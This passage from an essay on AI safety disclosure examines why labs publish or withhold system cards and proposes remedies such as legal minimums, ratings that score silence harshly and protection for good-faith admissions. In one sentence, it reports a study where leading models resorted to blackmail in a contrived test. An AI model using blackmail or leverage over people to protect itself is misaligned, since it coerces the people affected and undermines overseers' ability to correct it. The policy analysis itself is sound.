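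Findings that one company publishes can also be used in stories about another company's silence. In July 2025, Fortune reported on xAI's missing test results for Grok 4 and explained why safety reports matter by citing a published Anthropic study, in which leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The article therefore gave readers bad news about models from OpenAI and Google as well. It also described troubling behaviour by Grok 4, such as searching for Elon Musk's views before answering political questions, but it had no test results from xAI to report.

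### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Five missing or late cards and a handful of awkward disclosures are far too few to show which kind of company gets more criticism. They are also a biased sample. A release without a card enters the record only if someone notices and complains, so a company that escaped criticism wouldn't appear in it. Cards that companies published on time and that drew no criticism are missing for a similar reason.

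Other differences between the cases also affect how much criticism a company gets. xAI released Grok 4 shortly after an earlier version had praised Hitler, which would have brought hostile coverage even if xAI had published a thorough system card. Google and OpenAI are famous enough to draw attention whatever they do, but a smaller company might release a model without a card and attract no criticism.

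Someone could test Calvin's claim better by listing every major release over several years, recording what each company published on release day, and counting critical articles over the next month. They would have to adjust for the company's fame and the model's power, and separate complaints about missing information from complaints about reported risks. Even then, the count wouldn't measure how much the criticism hurt, since one lawsuit could matter more to a company than 200 angry posts.

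The critics in these cases were also mostly specialists. They knew that a card was normal and objected when it was missing, much as the theory expects of a sceptical audience. But the unravelling argument also requires them to conclude that the risk must be high, and they did not. They mostly complained that they couldn't judge it. Ordinary customers may not have known that a document was missing, and there is no evidence in these cases that many of them left.

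The second half of Calvin's argument, that companies will disclose less, does not fit later events especially well. OpenAI published a very long card for GPT-6 Astra seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than about Deep Think. New laws and more dangerous models may explain much of this, and the companies might have published even more if disclosure had drawn less criticism.

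### A legal minimum for every company

Four remedies could improve the incentives. A legal minimum is the most dependable because it works even when the public isn't paying attention. In the invented example, it would make C and D publish even if everyone trusted them. Bankston called for enforceable transparency rules in April 2025, arguing that companies were not keeping even their basic voluntary promises. According to *False Modesty*, compulsory disclosure can also help the company that discloses, because the company no longer looks too eager to announce good news.

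Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the floor set by SB 53 as very low: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, describes it honestly and follows it, changing it when needed. This gives companies an incentive to keep their plans vague, because detailed promises give critics more ways to show that a company broke one. OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded from the events of February 2026 that a vague plan is safer.

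Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for the plan as well as for the report. For runtime upgrades, they could require every large developer to state in its plan the largest inference budget it has tested and what it would do before selling a bigger one. A company could then no longer avoid addressing this by leaving it out of its plan.

### Ratings that treat silence as the worst case

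A rating organisation could treat silence with suspicion on the public's behalf. If a company published no result for biological weapons, for example, it would receive the worst mark in that area until it did. Marking each area separately would stop a company from escaping the penalty by publishing at length about something else.

To get every company to publish, the rater would have to score silence more harshly than a fair estimate. Suppose criticism still adds 20 points to a company's apparent score in the invented example, and the rater scores silence at 60, the true score of the worst company. C would stay silent, because publishing would make it look like a 70. If the rater scored silence at 100, all four companies would publish, and even D would do better, with an 80 instead of a 100.

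But a 100 for silence would be a penalty rather than a measure of how dangerous the model was, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding. Grok 4 would have received the worst mark in July 2025 and a much better one after its card appeared, although the model might not have changed. A rater should therefore label the mark "no information", apply it only to releases powerful enough to need a report, and accept a short explanation of why older results still hold. OpenAI could have avoided the penalty for GPT-4.1 by publishing a page of evidence.

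Jin and colleagues suggest a gentler approach in their VoxEU article on an early version of the study. When they told receivers what share of senders had disclosed at each quality level, receivers guessed better and senders disclosed more. Nobody could compile the same figures for AI, because nobody knows the true risk of the models whose makers stayed silent. A public list of late and missing cards would at least help people notice when a company hasn't disclosed.

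### Credit for candour, and protection for good faith

Critics can also make publishing less damaging for a company by judging its openness separately from its safety. In the Deep Think case, Mowshowitz wanted people to praise Anthropic and OpenAI for doing better than Google, even where they fell short, and to criticise Google sharply for publishing nothing on release day. By the same approach, OpenAI would get credit for disclosing how it interpreted its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, and separate criticism for choosing that interpretation so late.

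In the example, suppose this kind of credit cut the penalty for publishing from 20 points to 4. With a sceptical audience, C would publish, because it would look like a 54 instead of a 55. With a trusting audience, it would still stay silent and receive a 35. Praise for candour therefore works best alongside something that penalises silence. It also has to stay separate from the verdict on safety, or companies will learn that they can excuse releasing a dangerous model by describing it frankly.

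Legal protection for good-faith disclosures would address a narrower problem, which is that a company's admissions can be used as evidence against it. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't definitively measure autonomy was useful to the public, but it also helped the company's accusers. If that happens with every such admission, a company's lawyers will tell it to stop making them. A law could provide that a company does not commit a violation merely by reporting a bad result, correcting an earlier claim or admitting that a test was inconclusive.

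The protection should not extend to what the company did with the model. If OpenAI's framework required safeguards that were not in place, an honest system card should not excuse their absence. A company that launches a stronger mode would be protected if it said that it had not repeated its tests for weapons risks and explained why, but not if it called the mode safe without evidence.
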